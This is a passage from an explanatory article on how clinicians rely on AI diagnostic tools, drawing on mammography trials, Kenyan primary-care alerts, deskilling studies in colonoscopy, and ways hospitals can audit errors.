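|---|---|---|
| Original readings in the screening programme | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without the tool | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with the tool | 75% | 86% |
| Tool alone | 69% | 96% |

The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and began to recall women on weaker evidence. That is plausible, but the original readings came from other radiologists, who knew about the women's symptoms and previous biopsies, so we can't attribute the gap between the first two rows to prevalence alone.

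The researchers had set the tool's cut-off to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and its output moved the study radiologists towards that level. With the tool, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had previously found but detected another 16 that they had missed. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124.

Nearly all the changes went from suspicious to normal. The first reading changed this way 66 times, 25 of them wrongly, and the second reading 102 times, 32 of them wrongly. The radiologists changed their minds most readily about subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, and rarely about scans they had rated highly suspicious. Their average time for the two readings fell from 21 seconds to 13.

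In ordinary screening, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would mean about 4 more missed cancers and 1,860 fewer false recalls per 10,000 women. But radiologists in ordinary screening don't recall a third of healthy women, so they have far fewer false recalls to avoid. The cut-off a hospital chooses for its tool may also influence, to some extent, how readily its radiologists recall women.

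### One reader or two in Swedish screening

The MASAI trial tested triage in patient care, using a tool that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The tool also highlighted suspicious findings. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the tool.

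Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that triage reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and that the programme detected 29% more cancers. The final results, in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), also give the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found after a normal screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the tool and 1.76 without it.

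The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so triage met their criterion for being no worse. AusDoc's headline overstates the trial's result, because the interval also includes increases of up to 18%.

These rates and the trial's sensitivity figures imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with the tool and 262 without it, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. So 76 extra detections came with only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and one round of screening can't show how many.

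These results measure cancer detection and give little evidence about reliance. The tool may have helped because radiologists accepted correct marks, or because two of them concentrated on the riskiest scans. Radiologists could still have overlooked some unmarked cancers that they would have found unaided. To find out, the researchers would need to know what each radiologist thought before seeing the marks. The greatest risk is that a scan showing cancer gets a low score, because only one radiologist then reads it. The interval-cancer rate suggests that missed cancers did not outweigh the gains, at least in this programme. Less experienced radiologists might get different results, according to AJMC.

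### An alert after a normal reading

The German PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, used software as a silent second reader in a national screening programme, covering about 463,000 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram and could choose whether to use the software. The software labelled some mammograms as normal in advance. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

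Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used the software and 5.7 when they did not, with similar recall rates. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the statistical adjustment did not account for.

The alerts provide more direct evidence about reliance. They appeared in about 4,000 examinations, and radiologists accepted them in a little over a quarter. Accepted alerts led to about 540 recalls and 200 cancer diagnoses, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers anyway.

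Only about one alert in 20 led to a diagnosis, so radiologists may have been right to reject most of them. Counting the wrong rejections would require following the women whose alerts were dismissed to see who later developed cancer. The "normal" labels, which radiologists see in advance, carry the opposite risk of trusting the algorithm too much. A radiologist who sees one may look less carefully, and no alert will follow if the label is wrong.

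### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult brings a similar safety net to general medicine. It runs in the medical-records software of Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, GPT-4o checks it and returns one of three signals:

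- A green tick means that the model has no concerns.
- A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up reports a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but does not have to follow it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. This was often too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

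Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, with a kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis. They also judged only written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes.

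At first, clinicians who saw the alerts left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then made the alerts more reliable, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

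A clinician who correctly overrules the tool leaves an alert unresolved, so a low share of unresolved alerts does not always show good judgement. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient could not keep medicine down. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits in which the last check of the diagnosis was red, so more than half of those diagnoses were acceptable. They also found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits that ended with a green tick, and the tick could easily have reassured the clinician.

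In a trial that followed from April to July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and counted how many patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. They published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
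| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool. The direction probably changed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

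An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 484 of these (716 minus 232) they had followed the advice partly or fully. In most of those they had presumably not followed it far enough, because the panel found the advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 cases.

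This is some of the clearest evidence of under-reliance in patient care, although the panel worked from records and the clinician had seen the patient. It also helps explain why the trial may have understated the tool's potential benefit. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline on a review of 2,000 visits, in which experts were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the detection of malnutrition in children. Patients' health did not measurably improve over two weeks, though better records may eventually lead to better care.

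### Several readers with the same advice

A laboratory could also try to guard against over-reliance by having several pathologists judge each slide and taking the majority answer. In the tumour-cell experiment described earlier, experts gave up a correct judgement in 7% of assisted estimates. If three pathologists did so independently, at least two of them would be misled on only 1.4% of slides. But if the same persuasive advice misled all three on the same 7% of slides, a majority vote would prevent none of those errors.

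A majority vote can increase errors on the hardest slides. If wrong advice has a 60% chance of swaying each of three pathologists, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time.

Shared advice seems to make people's answers more alike. The veterinary radiologists agreed with one another more when they saw the tool's output from the start (a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.49), and pathologists in the iSight experiment agreed more after they saw advice. The Swedish reader study comes closer to testing a group safeguard, because its radiologists made two separate readings and discussed every scan that either reading had flagged. With the tool, they still missed 39 cancers they had found without it. Everyone in the discussion could see the same scores and marks.

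A laboratory could make a vote more independent by hiding the tool's output from one of the pathologists and discussing any slide on which that pathologist disagrees with the others. To test this, researchers would have to vary how many pathologists in a group see the same wrong advice and count how often the majority gives up a correct diagnosis.

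## Discovering errors and learning from outcomes

Some wrong diagnoses will reach patients however a hospital divides the reading between clinicians and algorithms. Recovering from one takes four steps: someone notices that something is wrong, finds out whether the tool or the clinician erred, corrects the patient's diagnosis, and relies on the tool differently in later cases.

Clinicians can complete some of these steps but not others. Suppose a physician using a detection tool calls a lung scan normal, and four months later the patient coughs up blood. The symptom reveals the error, and a new scan and a biopsy give the right diagnosis. But the physician can treat the patient without checking whether the tool missed the tumour or the physician dismissed a correct mark. A physician who wrongly blames the tool will trust it less afterwards, when they should instead examine its marks more carefully.

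Errors are harder to notice when experts differ widely about what is normal. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation of treatment decisions, physicians chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials. Their first doses for the same patient varied so much that an unsafe recommendation might not have looked strange. Physicians whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so looking for unusual prescribers would not have reliably found those at risk.

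Disagreement with the tool is a good reason to look again, but it doesn't show whether the clinician or the tool is wrong. In a reader study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the tool's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They rejected the tool's answer in 104 of these and were right in only 33. Specialist professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, and junior residents in 8 of 48. Finding the error requires further evidence, such as a second test. With a search tool like SMILY, clinicians can also crop the image to see which part produced the odd result.

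When clinicians learn that a tool has made an error, they have to decide how much to change the way they use it. If the tool has been wrong in 5 of 100 cases, one more error makes it 6 of 101, which is hardly a reason to treat it differently. But if three of those six errors involved patients with metal implants, and only ten such patients were among the 101 cases, clinicians should be wary of using the tool for that group. Few people could work this out from memory, because they would also have to count the cases without errors.

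### Why outcomes teach so little

If a missed cancer comes to light two years later, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day will have read some 40,000 more by then. The hospital may also have updated the software, so the lesson could be about a version it no longer uses.

Clinicians also see only the results of what they chose to do. If a radiologist recalls a woman because an algorithm wrongly flagged her scan, further tests will usually reveal the mistake within weeks. If the radiologist dismisses a correct flag, the woman doesn't get a biopsy, and nobody learns of the mistake unless the cancer is found later.

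Treatment outcomes are also hard to learn from, because many patients get better anyway. In a hypothetical example, half of all patients with a disease recover whether or not they take a drug. A tool selects 60 of 100 patients as likely to benefit, and the doctor treats only those.

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the tool | 30 of 60 recovered | No patients |
| Not selected | No patients | 20 of 40 recovered |

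After watching 30 people recover on the drug, the doctor may well conclude that both the drug and the tool work. The 20 patients who recovered without the drug show otherwise, but they have less reason to come back to the clinic, and the doctor may never count them. Even a useless drug will seem to succeed more often if the doctor prescribes it to more people. If the doctor treated 80 patients instead, 40 would appear to be successes.

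Even a doctor who counted every patient could not fully test the tool, because no selected patients went untreated and no unselected patients were treated. Suppose the drug raises every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, so that the tool's selection is worthless. The doctor would still see 42 of the 60 selected patients recover and only 8 of the other 40, which would make the selection look excellent. If the doctor had treated the other 40 as well, 28 of them would have recovered, 20 more than did.

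### Physicians who could see that the labels were wrong

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) put physicians in roughly this position but let them fill in the empty cells. The physicians chose whom to treat, so the task tests learning from outcomes, not diagnosis. The 223 participants came from Prolific, an online survey platform. They reported their own profession, and the researchers checked it only by asking again.

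Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the treatment and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Both groups recovered at the same rates, so the labels did not help predict recovery. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the treatment was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment as the correct answer.

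| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

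In both experiments, the physicians treated more of the patients whom the AI rated as more sensitive to the drug, and thought the drug worked better in those patients. In the first experiment, they withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the "lowly sensitive" patients. In the second, they believed that a useless drug had a substantial effect in both groups.

The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients hardly differed between the experiments, although the correct answer fell from 50 to 0. Both ratings were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have rated how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. The scale ran from "completely ineffective" to "completely effective", which could easily be read that way. That reading can't explain the gap between the two groups, though, because treated patients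 recovered equally often in both.

The physicians' own choices also skewed the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show how often such patients recover without treatment. Physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients rated the treatment as more effective for them (a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second). They may have believed in the treatment because they had seen more recoveries after it, or prescribed it more because they already believed in it.

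After seeing 60 patients in the first experiment, the physicians still rated the reliability of the AI's classification at an average of 3.65 out of 5, even though its labels were useless. Those who rated the AI as more reliable did not treat significantly more patients or differ significantly in how closely they followed its labels. Vinas and colleagues dropped the question from the second experiment, so there is no such rating for the useless drug.

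How badly the physicians reasoned is debatable. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily make the recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points, so a physician who began by believing the labels had some reason to keep an open mind. The researchers accept that deferring to the AI might be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and nobody has said whether the system is validated. They still think the effectiveness ratings should have followed the evidence more closely. The second experiment supports them, because the average physician saw about 19 untreated "lowly sensitive" patients and about 13 of them recovered.

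It is unclear whether the labels had this influence because they came from a machine, since no group saw the same labels from a human expert. The team had earlier found much the same pattern in lay volunteers when it did not present the classification as the work of AI. Physicians in a real clinic would have more information, including the patient's history and tests, but they would rarely get such fast or complete feedback.

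### Colonoscopy after the tool is switched off

Clinicians who get poor feedback depend on their own skill to notice a tool's errors, and regular use of the tool might erode that skill. The best-known evidence comes from a study of patient care, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced a polyp-detection tool in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

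The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that the endoscopists had become less motivated and less focused when the tool was off.

Other changes at the centres could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by making endoscopists rushed or tired. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence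 in Colonoscopy*, writes that it isn't clear whether all the later patients examined without the tool were assigned to that group at random.

Examinations with the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the rate before its introduction, though not significantly so after adjustment. Busier days or different patients could have lowered detection in all examinations, or the endoscopists could have lost skill, with the tool making up only part of the loss in either case. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the endoscopists may mainly have missed smaller growths.

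If the loss is real, it also affects how to read trials of these tools. A trial in the later period would have shown a gain of 2.9 points with the tool, from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the rate had been higher still before the tool was introduced. Zhou considers this hard to apply to earlier trials without knowing whether their unassisted endoscopists had used such tools before.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among endoscopists who used an artificial intelligence tool. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the tool. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

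| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the tool was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss is possible. The less experienced endoscopists were learning throughout the trial, and their ordinary progress could have masked some harm caused by the tool. Three of them did very few examinations after its removal.

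The trial is only a partial rebuttal in any case, because the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the tool, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss might fade once the tool is gone, but that would do little to reassure a hospital that plans to keep using it.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect, since its endoscopists worked both with and without a tool from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without the tool did not decline, and that endoscopists who started with high detection rates continued to improve. The study covered 53 endoscopists at one centre and was not randomised, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers say in their *Reply to Henry and East* (February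 2026) that studies of this question differ too much to allow definitive conclusions.

On this evidence, a loss of skill is possible but unproven. None of the three studies measured whether endoscopists could still catch the tool's mistakes. An endoscopist might still be able to find polyps unaided but look less carefully while the tool is running.

### Errors that show up only in the records

A hospital can compare thousands of cases and find patterns that no single clinician could see. The simplest method is to log every disagreement between clinician and tool and add the outcome once it is known. The log should include the clinician's final diagnosis as well as the first. In the ear study, clinicians gave up 46 correct diagnoses, and in 33 of those cases their first diagnosis had matched the tool's. A log that compared only first diagnoses with the tool's advice would have missed those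 33 cases.

A disagreement log cannot show errors that the clinician and the tool share. In the earlier example of 200 patients, the two agreed from the start on 145 and were both wrong about 10 of them. If an independent specialist reviewed 30 of the 145 at random, the sample would contain about two of the shared errors on average, and would contain none about 9% of the time.

Audits like this work poorly in screening, where errors are much rarer. With one missed cancer in every 1,575 unflagged examinations, a random sample of 500 would probably include none. A hospital would do better to review scans that scored just below the cut-off and the earlier mammograms of every woman later diagnosed with cancer.

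To detect drift early, a hospital can track the share of cases the tool flags, which it can measure before outcomes are known. The screening tool described earlier would flag about 110 of 2,000 women a month. If that rose to 150 after the hospital bought a new scanner, someone should investigate. But if the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, it would flag only three or four fewer of the roughly 12 women with cancer, a drop too small to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation. Flag counts are good for detecting a surge of false alarms but nearly useless for detecting misses, so a hospital also has to follow up patients the tool did not flag, as the outside evaluators of the Epic Sepsis Model did.

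Incident reports can add detail that statistics lack, provided they record the software version, what it displayed and what the clinician thought before seeing it. But they depend on someone noticing the error, so they will tend to contain more false alarms than misses. Public incident lists also need careful reading. The OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) classifies the experiments by Vinas and colleagues as an AI incident that indirectly led to potential harm to patients' health, although the patients were fictitious.

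Stanford's outpatient endoscopy unit tried the same brand of tool as the Norwegian trial for three months, then stopped using it because of its own results, according to Zhou, who works there. Endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the tool and 41.8% without it. The difference was not significant, and the confidence interval ran from 17% lower odds of finding an adenoma with the tool to 56% higher, so the unit may have given up a useful product. Still, its results did not clearly show the large gains reported in published trials.

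The unit also monitors each endoscopist's detection rate and inspection time and helps those with low rates improve. A hospital that keeps using such a tool could use the same records to watch for whether endoscopists are losing skill, by switching the tool off for a random share of examinations and reporting those results separately.
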